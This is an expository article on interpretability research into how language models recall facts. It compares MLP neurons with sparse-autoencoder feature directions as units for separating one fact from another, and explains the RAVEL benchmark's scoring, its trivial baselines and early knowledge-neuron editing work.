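# Neurons and learned features as separable units of factual recall in language models

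## How does a language model recall a fact, and what are neurons and features?

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and they learn many facts in the process. For example, a model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". Researchers can pause a model partway through a run, overwrite some of the numbers inside it and let it continue. Can they do this so that the model completes the first sentence with "Japan" but still completes the second with "French"?

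The question matters to anyone who wants to correct one fact without damaging related facts, or to know what the parts of a network represent. The two candidate parts are neurons and feature directions. A neuron is, roughly, a single number that the network computes. A feature direction is a pattern across many such numbers, and researchers often look for it with a second network, a sparse autoencoder. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned the Paris question into a benchmark covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To compare neurons with features, we first need to know where in the model the facts about Paris sit when the model uses them, and which of at least three meanings of "neuron" is intended.

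### From "Paris" to "France"

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model maps each token to a vector (a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues studied) and then revises that vector layer by layer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe the revision that one layer makes at one position as a sum:

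$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{old}} + \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{m}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $\mathbf{m}$ is the output of its feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each layer adds to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The attention block carries information from one position to another, while the MLP block works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, here the one above "of", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

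In models of this type, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The vector at "Paris" therefore can't depend on the later words "is in the country of", so it has to hold facts for any question that might follow, such as the city's country, continent, language or time zone. The same constraint is why Huang and colleagues intervene at the last token of the entity's name, where information about the entity probably collects.

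Geva and colleagues traced how information reaches the final position in two older models, GPT-2 (the 48-layer version) and GPT-J (28 layers), using about 1,200 facts per model that the model completed correctly. They blocked attention from the final position to the subject's tokens, over a window of several layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which express the relation ("is in the country of"), cut it by 35 to 45%, with the drop occurring in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

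By that stage the subject's vector encodes many facts about the subject. Geva and colleagues showed this by converting the vector at the subject's last token into vocabulary tokens, as if it were the model's output, and measuring what share of the top 50 appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, with common words removed. For "Iron Man" the list in GPT-2 included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, and they call this build-up of facts enrichment. When they zeroed the MLP outputs at that position for ten consecutive early layers, the share fell by about 88%. Zeroing the attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%. They acknowledge that converting a middle layer's vector into tokens is only an approximation, but both results rely on it, so it does not easily explain the difference.

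The last step is extraction. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the model's answer was the top token in an update that at least one attention block wrote to the final position. The same was true of MLP blocks in 31.3% of queries. The answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does more than copy; it picks the answer out from many candidates. For 30.2% of these extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues also found an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention block) whose parameters link the subject to the answer. Some factual knowledge therefore seems to lie outside the MLP blocks.

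This picture may not apply to every model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) corrupted the subject's vectors with noise and then restored one component at a time to see which brought the answer back. Early MLP blocks mattered most in GPT and Llama models, but early attention mattered most in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. One follow-up test did not confirm the Qwen result, because cutting those attention layers out of the restored run hardly changed anything. A harsher test, which set their outputs to zero, did confirm it. The main experiments used small models and 100 facts each, so they are only a reason not to assume that MLP neurons hold the facts in every model.

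Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how many layers a model needs to recall a single fact. They took the subject's vector at some layer, fed it unchanged to all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. They then tried to leave out layers below that point by feeding them the vector of a different subject, for example Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. This left a chain of about six steps in the Llama model and eight in the Qwen model, counting the initial embedding. In just over 80% of cases, they also found a longer, deeper chain that produced the same answer. They leave open whether the model uses these backup chains when nobody interferes with it.

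A neuron inside an MLP block belongs to one layer and supplies one contribution among many, while the residual stream at a given layer holds the sum of the earlier layers' contributions. Intervening on a direction in the residual stream can therefore affect a fact that several layers assembled together. This gives directions an advantage over neurons, whether or not the directions were learned.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) give a dissenting account of the MLP's role in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts in its subject vectors, each a sum of the subject's attributes, while a small MLP selects the attribute that the relation calls for. They trained such models on synthetic facts, froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitably constructed new vectors, and found that the same MLP handled new facts. If large models work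 this way, an MLP neuron would be more like a selector for "country" than a store for "Paris is in France", but the evidence from pretrained models is preliminary. Facts that change over time may involve a further route. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), a study of four open models, reports that the date in a prompt acts partly through the subject's vector and partly through MLP blocks at the final position, and describes the two contributions as additive.

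### Three things called neurons

Inside an MLP block the computation has two steps. Write $\mathbf{u}$ for the block's input, and leave out bias terms and normalization:

$$\mathbf{h} = \sigma(W_I\,\mathbf{u}), \qquad \mathbf{m} = W_F\,\mathbf{h}$$

The matrix $W_I$ maps the input to a longer vector, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and the down-projection $W_F$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. (Llama models also multiply the output of $\sigma$, entry by entry, by another projection of the input.) An *MLP neuron* is one entry of $\mathbf{h}$. When neuron $j$ has the value $h_j$, the block adds $h_j$ times column $j$ of $W_F$ to the residual stream, so a single MLP neuron changes entries across the whole stream.

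Some studies use "neuron" for a coordinate of the MLP output, an entry of $\mathbf{m}$. Each such entry is a weighted sum over all the MLP neurons in the block:

$$m_k = \sum_j (W_F)_{kj}\,h_j$$

Others use "neuron" to mean a *residual coordinate*, one entry of $\mathbf{x}$, which sums the contributions of every block so far. Huang and colleagues use the word this way, as do Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, which applies part of the RAVEL benchmark to a small model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, stress the difference between the two meanings and work with entries of $\mathbf{h}$.

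The architecture gives the axes of $\mathbf{h}$ a role that the axes of the residual stream and the MLP output lack. Suppose we rotate the residual stream, so that every $\mathbf{x}$ becomes $Q\mathbf{x}$. If we also replace $W_I$ with $W_I Q^{\top}$ and $W_F$ with $QW_F$, and adjust the attention and output matrices to match, every MLP neuron keeps its old value and the model makes the same predictions. Yet each coordinate of the residual stream and of the MLP output is now a mixture of the old ones, so the original axes were arbitrary. We can't rotate $\mathbf{h}$ in the same way, because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and rotating a vector before applying $\sigma$ generally gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. A set of axes that the architecture singles out like this is called a *privileged basis*, and it gives some reason to hope that a single MLP neuron might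 mean something on its own.

Trained models do not fully fit the argument, because some residual coordinates behave differently from the rest. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) at the AI company Anthropic, tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates dimension by dimension. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation by reporting that the unusual coordinates did not appear when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. Individual residual coordinates can therefore be special in practice, but this comes from the training procedure and gives no reason to expect one coordinate to represent "country" and another "language".

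### Feature directions and sparse autoencoders

Even MLP neurons often have no simple interpretation. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to, or takes part in, several unrelated concepts. One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that cannot all be at right angles. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) presents this link as a hypothesis, and a neuron can be polysemantic even if the hypothesis is wrong.

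If single entries of a vector are the wrong units, combinations of entries may work better. A *feature direction* is a direction $\mathbf{d}$ in activation space, usually spread over many neurons, that is proposed to represent one concept. For example, suppose a model reads the country from the sum of two activations, $x_1 + x_2$, and the language from their difference, $x_1 - x_2$. Changing either activation alone changes both facts. Adding the same amount to both activations, which is a move along the direction $(1, 1)$, changes the country but not the language.

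In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature simply as a subspace of a representation (a direction is a one-dimensional subspace). Although the word "feature" suggests that the subspace means something, this definition leaves that to be tested by experiment.

Someone still has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for them without labels, by learning to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a list of feature activations $\mathbf{f}$ from the vector $\mathbf{x}$, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

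$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vectors $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction of *dictionary feature* $i$, and $f_i$ is that feature's activation on the input at hand. Training minimizes a loss with two terms, averaged over many activation vectors:

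$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The squared distance penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sum of the absolute activations, weighted by $\lambda$, encourages sparsity, meaning that most features are zero. Neither term measures whether features match human concepts such as countries. Researchers hope that sparse features will match such concepts, but they have to test this after training.

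The sparsity term has an awkward side effect. Take one active feature with a direction of length 1 and a true strength $a$. The loss $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the autoencoder systematically underestimates the feature. The top-k variant, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared with other designs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, avoids this. It keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero:

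$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

Because $k$ now fixes the sparsity, the variant no longer needs the penalty, which pushed the activations down. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses the variant for this reason.

A dictionary has several times more features than the vector it rewrites has coordinates. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, and Huang and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the 4,096 residual coordinates of Llama2-7B. Only a few features are active on any one token. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses $k = 64$ active features per token for two models with one to two billion parameters. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixes only the average, at values such as 16 or 32, and lets the number vary from token to token,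 on the reasoning that some activations hold less information than others.

No SAE reproduces its input perfectly. The exact relation is

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. Anyone who changes a feature and then runs the model on the decoded vector has thrown $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ away as well, so some of the effect may come from the loss of $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger the error, the less faithful the SAE is to the model under study. One can also add only the *change* in the feature to the original vector, which keeps $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ in place, though any part of a fact that sits in $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ then stays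 out of reach.

The size of the reconstruction error is a poor guide to what information is missing. Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the vector above a city's name in layer 1 of GPT-2 small with an SAE's reconstruction of it and changed nothing else. On the prompts for their country test, an SAE from OpenAI preserved 95% of the model's knowledge of the cities. Two SAEs from Apollo Research had similar reconstruction errors, both far larger than the OpenAI SAE's, but the model kept 67% of its knowledge with one and 1% with the other.

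### Changing an activation and changing a weight

Experimenters act on these units through interchange interventions and weight edits. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they run the model on a source prompt such as "Tokyo is a large city", record a unit's value, and put that value into the same unit while the model processes a base prompt such as "Paris is in the country of". This leaves the weights unchanged, so later runs are unaffected. A weight edit changes entries of matrices such as $W_F$, which affects every later run that uses those entries, including runs on untested prompts. For an MLP neuron $j$, holding its value at zero on every input has the same effect as deleting column $j$ of $W_F$. A dictionary feature has no column of its own in the model, so changing it permanently requires either leaving the SAE attached or spreading the change over many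 weights. A successful patch does not show where to edit. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, it supports the claim that intervening at that point changes the output under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the unit *is* the mechanism. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the best places to edit a fact often differ from the places where tracing methods locate it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this happens because recall passes through several necessary steps, and an edit can succeed at any of them, whether or not the fact is stored there.

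## What does it mean for two facts to be causally separable, and how is it measured?

If a patch makes the model complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", the patched numbers affect which country the model names. To find out whether they affect only the country, an experimenter has to apply the same patch while the model answers a different question about Paris.

Separability is a property of a set of units, a model and a pair of attributes. Let $U$ be a set of units in a model, for example all the residual coordinates at one layer above the last token of a city's name. Attribute $A$ is *causally separable* from attribute $B$ in $U$ if $U$ has a subset $S$ such that some intervention on $S$ changes the model's answer about $A$ but not its answer about $B$. The claim that "country and language are separable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model and the units. In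 Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues could change the model's answer about a city's country at layer 8 only by also changing about half of its answers to other questions, compared with about a fifth at layer 16.

The same subset has to work for every city. If an experimenter could pick a new one for each pair of cities, a search through thousands of numbers might find one that works for Paris and Tokyo by luck. The definition is also directional, since it may be possible to change the country without changing the continent but not the reverse. Because the definition only requires that a suitable subset exist, finding one that works on new cities establishes separability, while failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

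### Copying a value from Tokyo to Paris

The definition needs a limit on what counts as an intervention. If experimenters could write any numbers into a layer, they could reproduce any edit along a feature direction by editing neurons, because moving along a direction changes many individual entries. Interchange interventions remove this freedom by requiring each unit to either keep its value from the base prompt or take its value from the source prompt.

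Let $\mathbf{x}_b$ and $\mathbf{x}_s$ be the activation vectors on the base and source prompts. When the units are single coordinates, a binary mask $\mathbf{m}$ has a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for each to keep, and the patched vector is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = (\mathbf{1}-\mathbf{m})\odot\mathbf{x}_b + \mathbf{m}\odot\mathbf{x}_s$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. When the units are directions, put $k$ directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other, into the rows of a matrix $V$. The patch then copies only the part of the source vector that lies along them:

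$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = (I - V^{\top}V)\,\mathbf{x}_b + V^{\top}V\,\mathbf{x}_s$$

For dictionary features, the experimenter encodes both vectors with the SAE, applies a mask to the two lists of feature activations, and decodes the result.

The choice of unit now makes a difference. Return to the imaginary model that reads the country from $x_1 + x_2$ and the language from $x_1 - x_2$, and suppose that Paris gives the vector $(3, 1)$ and Tokyo gives $(5, 5)$. To move Paris to Japan and keep its French, we need Tokyo's sum, 10, and Paris's difference, 2. A mask over the two coordinates can produce only four vectors:

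| Patched vector | Sum (country) | Difference (language) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| (5, 1) | 6 | 4 |
| (3, 5) | 8 | −2 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 0 |

None of them works. A patch along the direction $(1, 1)$ gives $(6, 4)$, which has the right sum and difference. In this model the two facts are separable along directions but not by coordinates, even though both describe the same two numbers.

Huang and colleagues prefer interchange to arbitrary edits because most conceivable edits would put the model into states that no input ever produces. Interchange only partly avoids this problem, since each copied value occurs on a real prompt, but a vector that combines the representation of Tokyo's country with the rest of the representation of Paris may not occur on any.

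### Three scores

To turn the definition into a measurement, Huang and colleagues count how often the patched model gives the desired answer. Let $A_E$ be the correct value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$, so that the country of Paris is France. Let $\hat{y}_S(x_E^A, x_{E'})$ be the model's answer to a base prompt that asks for attribute $A$ of entity $E$, after the units in $S$ have taken their values from a source prompt about another entity $E'$. Writing $\Pr$ for the percentage of test cases in which a statement holds, the scores for a target attribute $A$ are

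$$\text{Cause} = \Pr\big[\hat{y}_S(x_E^A, x_{E'}) = A_{E'}\big]$$

$$\text{Isolation} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Pr\big[\hat{y}_S(x_E^B, x_{E'}) = B_E\big]$$

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

where $n$ is the number of attributes. A high Cause score means that the patch carries the source's value across, and a high Isolation score means that the other answers stay as they were.

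Take Paris as the base, "Tokyo is a large city" as the source prompt and the country as the target. The experimenter runs the patched model on three prompts, which ask for the country, the continent and the language of Paris. Four possible outcomes would score as follows:

| Country | Continent | Language | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Europe | French | 100 | 100 | 100 |
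| Japan | Europe | Japanese | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Japan | Asia | Japanese | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| France | Europe | French | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The last two rows have the same Disentangle score, although one patch changed every answer and the other changed none, so the average is hard to interpret without its two component scores. The average can also hide a failure on one pair of attributes. With six attributes, a patch that always changes the language along with the country but leaves the other four unchanged would still get an Isolation score of 80 and a Disentangle score of 90. A reader interested in country and language needs the scores for that pair.

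### The RAVEL benchmark

The full name of Huang and colleagues' benchmark is Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models. It covers five types of entity:

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
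| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | biological category, color, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

The record for Seattle in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL* lists North America, the United States, English, latitude 48, longitude −122 and the time zone America/Los_Angeles. Huang and colleagues chose attributes that relate to each other in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but its time zone only helps predict its country. Latitude and longitude are mostly unrelated, but both are numbers from overlapping ranges.

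Some templates leave an attribute of the entity to be filled in, either at the end of a sentence such as "Paris is in the continent of" or in an unfinished record in JSON, a common data format. Others, taken from Wikipedia, mention the entity but leave no attribute to fill in. Base prompts always use the first kind of template, but source prompts can use either.

If a model can't name the language spoken in Paris, it can't be used to test whether a patch preserves that fact. Huang and colleagues therefore kept the entities and templates on which the model does best. For Llama2-7B this left 2,800 entities across all five types, including 800 cities. The model answered 97.1% of prompts correctly on these cities and the 90 city templates that were kept. Latitudes and longitudes within two degrees of the true value counted as correct. GPT-2 small is much weaker, so Chaudhary and Geiger put five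 worked examples before each question, and they still had only 40 cities, all with one-token names. Results on either model therefore concern facts that the model recalls reliably, and separability could be different for facts that it recalls less reliably.

Huang and colleagues split the data in two ways to test whether a chosen subset generalizes. The Entity setting uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for the final test, with the same templates throughout. The Context setting splits the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same. The Entity setting can be much harder, as a side experiment with linear classifiers shows. Classifiers trained to read a city's latitude from its activation vector at layer 7 were right 100% of the time on new templates but only 18% of the time on new cities. Classifiers trained to read the city's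 country were right 100% and 78% of the time, respectively. A classifier can memorize the latitude of each training city, which doesn't help it with new cities.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) later adapted the design to compare sparse autoencoders with each other, and trained a binary mask to choose which dictionary features to copy.

### What trivial interventions score

A Disentangle score of 50 or even 70 should be compared with the score of an intervention that separates nothing. Suppose first that the source and base entities differ on every attribute. An intervention that changes nothing never produces the source's country, so its Cause score is 0, and it never disturbs another answer, so its Isolation score is 100. Its Disentangle score is the average of the two, 50. Swapping everything gives a Cause score of 100 and an Isolation score of 0, which also average to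 50.

Real cities often share attributes. If Rome is the source and Paris the base, swapping everything changes the country to Italy and leaves the continent as Europe, which counts as a perfect result. Consider two attributes, a target and one to preserve. If source and base agree on the attribute to preserve in $s$ percent of the pairs, then

$$\text{Disentangle}(\text{swap everything}) = \frac{100 + s}{2}$$

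Likewise, if they agree on the target in $t$ percent of the pairs, doing nothing already gives the "right" target value in those cases:

$$\text{Disentangle}(\text{change nothing}) = \frac{t + 100}{2}$$

Many more pairs of cities share a continent than a country. So the better trivial strategy is to swap everything when the target is the country, and to change nothing when the target is the continent. If 40% of pairs share a continent, each strategy scores 70 on the target where it is better.

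Chaudhary and Geiger made 1,600 source-base pairs for each target from their 40 cities. Since 40 × 40 is 1,600, the pairs apparently include every combination, even a city with itself, so many must share a continent. In layer 1, the mask they trained over residual coordinates copied 89% of the coordinates to change the country and 12% to change the continent, and it scored 71 and 72. The country mask is close to swapping everything and the continent mask is close to swapping nothing. These two trivial strategies would get the same scores if somewhat over 40% of the pairs shared a continent, so a score in the low seventies on this task is weak evidence of any separation. Chaudhary and Geiger do not draw this conclusion, but they plot the scores of empty interventions next to their results.

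The formulas make two assumptions that don't quite hold: that the model answers every unpatched prompt correctly, and that swapping everything transfers all the facts. With 97.1% accuracy on the city prompts and no shared values, leaving the model unpatched would score about 48.6 instead of 50. When Huang and colleagues replaced the whole residual vector above the entity's last token in Llama2-7B, the average score was only 40.5 in the Entity setting and 39.5 in the Context setting, worse than leaving the model unpatched. Since Cause and Isolation must add up to twice the average, Cause was at most 81 in the Entity setting, so the full swap often failed to transfer the new fact. One likely reason is that earlier tokens of a long name still carry information about the base entity. Another is that, in later layers, the model may already have copied the fact to other positions.

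An experimenter can also estimate the floor by choosing units at random. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) did this with the city data and the scoring rules of another benchmark, MIB, in which the question is about the target attribute in half of the test pairs. In Gemma 2 2B, patching a random subspace gave the desired answer 61% of the time for continent, 50% for country and 55% for language, averaged over layers. The published figures were 64%, 49% and 53% for a trained mask over SAE features, and 66%, 53% and 54% for a trained mask over coordinates. Patching the random subspace probably changes few answers, in which case its score mostly reflects how often two cities share the attribute, which is about 22% of the time for continent, 10% for language and almost never for country. Either way, training improved the masks very little by this measure.

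The floor can even be the maximum score. Muratore and Mathis also used a task in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Swapping one variable in that task, the identity of the repeated name, doesn't change which answer counts as correct. Making no intervention scored 100%, slightly more than every trained method.

### Evidence that answers a different question

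Researchers sometimes use several other measurements in place of a test of separability. The most familiar is *ablation*, which sets a unit to zero or to its mean to see what the model loses. This tests whether the model needs the unit, not whether the unit can change one fact alone. Suppose two neurons each carry the country of Paris and either is enough. Ablating one changes nothing, but copying the values of both from Tokyo may change the model's answer for the country to Japan without changing its answer for the language. Ablating a neuron that every fact about Paris depends on has a large effect, even though that neuron doesn't separate any of those facts. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful patch also doesn't show that the model needs the unit. Hochman and colleagues found backup chains in factual recall, which suggests that the difference between needing a unit and being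 able to change a fact through it matters in practice.

A second kind of evidence comes from activations alone. Suppose one dictionary feature is active only on French cities and another only on cities where people speak French. Their activations distinguish the two facts, but the features may not control them separately. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that distinguish concepts also control them separately. They generated sentences from a grammar and labeled each one for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, which let them control how strongly the concepts correlated. They then used several types of SAE to analyze the activations of two language models.

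One of their measures asks how many concepts a feature helps to predict. If $r_j$ is the share of the feature's predictive importance that goes to concept $j$, then

$$D = 1 + \sum_j r_j \log r_j$$

A feature that predicts a single concept has $D = 1$, and one that predicts all concepts equally has $D = 0$, when the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. The SAE features scored high and the raw coordinates of the activation vectors did not, so the SAE features were clearly better separated when judged by activations. But when Mueller and colleagues steered the best feature for one concept by shifting its activation, several other concepts often changed too.

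This can happen because an SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, while the effect of changing the feature depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers use that direction. Changing a feature that is active only on French cities could still shift the model's activations along a direction that later layers use to determine the language.

Mueller and colleagues also found that steering two features together had roughly the sum of their separate effects. This doesn't show that the features are separable, because each can change several concepts even if the two don't interfere with each other. The experiment does show that a feature that activates selectively for one concept can still change others when steered. It doesn't measure how often factual features fail, because it used general properties of sentences rather than facts about cities, and because steering moves a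 feature by an amount the experimenter chooses instead of copying a value from a source prompt.

Some papers use "causally separable" in other senses. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) repeats a definition from Kiho Park and colleagues, by which two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is well defined. Country and language qualify, for example, because we can imagine a French-speaking Japan. This definition is about the concepts, so two concepts can meet it even if a particular model mixes them up. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) builds on that work and treats a near-zero inner product between two concepts' directions, after correcting for how the model's vectors vary, as a sign that the concepts are approximately separable. This test doesn't involve intervening on the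 model. It is also weak evidence because even random concepts become nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically around 1/64.

Finally, the standard tests for *circuits*, subsets of a model's components that supposedly carry out a task, are faithfulness and completeness. A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the task when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. It is complete if nothing outside it contributes to the task, so that ablating the circuit destroys performance. Both tests apply to one task at a time. The circuit for naming a city's country and the circuit for naming its language could both pass while sharing every neuron at the city name's token position. In that case, intervening on any subset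 of those neurons might never change one answer without the other. A small, faithful circuit made of neurons is therefore evidence that neurons are a compact way to describe a computation, but it doesn't show that they separate two facts.

### When one fact entails another

Country and continent, the pair that Chaudhary and Geiger chose, are awkward to test because a city's country determines its continent, except in a few countries such as Russia that span two. To pass the test, a patch from Tokyo to Paris must make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe, and no real city is in both. By Park's definition, these two concepts aren't candidates for separation.

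Testing only pairs for which the desired result is possible would defeat the test. A city can be in the source's country and on the base's continent only when both cities are on the same continent, as Rome and Paris are. For those pairs, swapping everything already passes. Only pairs from different continents could reveal a failure of isolation, and for them the desired result is geographically impossible.

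When changing the country also changes the continent, the reason may lie in the model or in the chosen units. The model may work out the continent from the country in a later layer, so changing the country would change the continent whatever unit we used. Or the vector above "Paris" may hold the two facts separately, but the chosen units mix them. Huang and colleagues warn that perfect Cause and Isolation scores may not be possible together, and they treat an inseparable pair as an insight into how the model organizes knowledge. But the failure of one kind of unit isn't enough to show that a pair is inseparable.

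Comparing several kinds of unit at the same place in the same model can help show whether a low score reflects the model or the choice of unit. Chaudhary and Geiger used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train directions that separated country from continent in the early layers of GPT-2 small, with a score of about 95. The two facts are therefore separable there, and low scores for coordinates or dictionary features do not reflect a limit of the model. In Llama2-7B, however, all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, although neither pair involves strict entailment. This suggests that the difficulty lies in the model, or at least in the one token position they examined. Language and continent were separable. Entailment is therefore not a reliable guide to which facts are hard to separate.

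Methods that learn without labels have particular trouble separating entailed facts, because they have to find the distinction in the data. Joshi and colleagues argue that we can't test whether two concepts vary independently unless we see cases where one changes without the other. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without extra assumptions, though in theory a few exceptions to the correlation are enough. In our example, Paris and Rome show the country changing while the continent stays the same, but there are almost no pairs of cities where the continent changes and the country doesn't.

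Entailment can also distort the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. Karvonen and colleagues use India and Asia to explain this effect, called feature absorption. If an SAE has one feature for India and another for Asia, both should be active on Mumbai. But because "India" implies "Asia", the SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the Asian part into its India feature, leaving the other feature to represent "Asia, except India". If an experimenter then tries to move Paris to Asia by copying the "Asia" feature from Mumbai, the patch transfers nothing, because the feature is inactive there. The failure would come from the SAE's feature, even if the model itself represents the continent perfectly well.

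For some purposes, a perfect Isolation score isn't desirable. Someone who edited a model to place Paris in Japan would presumably want it to place Paris in Asia too. RAVEL, the benchmark from Huang and colleagues, tests for separation, so a patch that changed the country and the continent together would count as a failure of isolation, even though the same behavior would be correct in an edited model. Huang and colleagues mention two model-editing benchmarks, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, that take such entailments into account.

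## What happened when researchers edited facts through single neurons?

Researchers began editing facts through MLP neurons about three years before RAVEL appeared, so the early papers don't report its Cause or Isolation scores. They usually report whether an edit changes the answer to the edited prompt (reliability, or efficacy), whether the change carries over to paraphrases (generalization), and whether unrelated answers stay the same (locality, or specificity). Locality resembles Isolation, but it mostly concerns other subjects. For example, after editing a model to place Paris in Japan, an experimenter checks that it still places Marseille in France, not that it still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

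### 2021: four neurons for a fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a model expresses each fact through a handful of MLP neurons, which they named knowledge neurons. They studied BERT, a model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. Their version had 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. They examined the neurons at the position of the blank, not those at the subject's name.

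They scored each neuron with a method called integrated gradients. Let $\bar{h}_j$ be the normal value of neuron $j$ on a prompt, and let $P(h_j)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter sets that neuron to $h_j$. The score is

$$\text{Attr}(j) = \bar{h}_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{h}_j)}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, they raised the neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and averaged the gradients along the way. A single gradient can mislead, for example when the probability has already leveled off at the neuron's normal value. As written, the formula moves only one neuron, so the integral equals $P(\bar{h}_j) - P(0)$, which is how much the probability would drop if we ablated that neuron alone. Like ablation, the score therefore misses neurons that back each other up.

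A neuron might also score high because it responds to the wording of the prompt. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues scored the neurons on about nine paraphrases of each fact. For each paraphrase, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum, then kept only those shared by most paraphrases. They first required a neuron to appear in 70% of the paraphrases, then adjusted this threshold until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. The final average was 4.13, but this small number is partly a product of the procedure, so it can't count as a discovery about BERT.

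Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. The low overlap between different relations suggests that country and language facts may be separable, although most of the pairs with different relations presumably concern different subjects.

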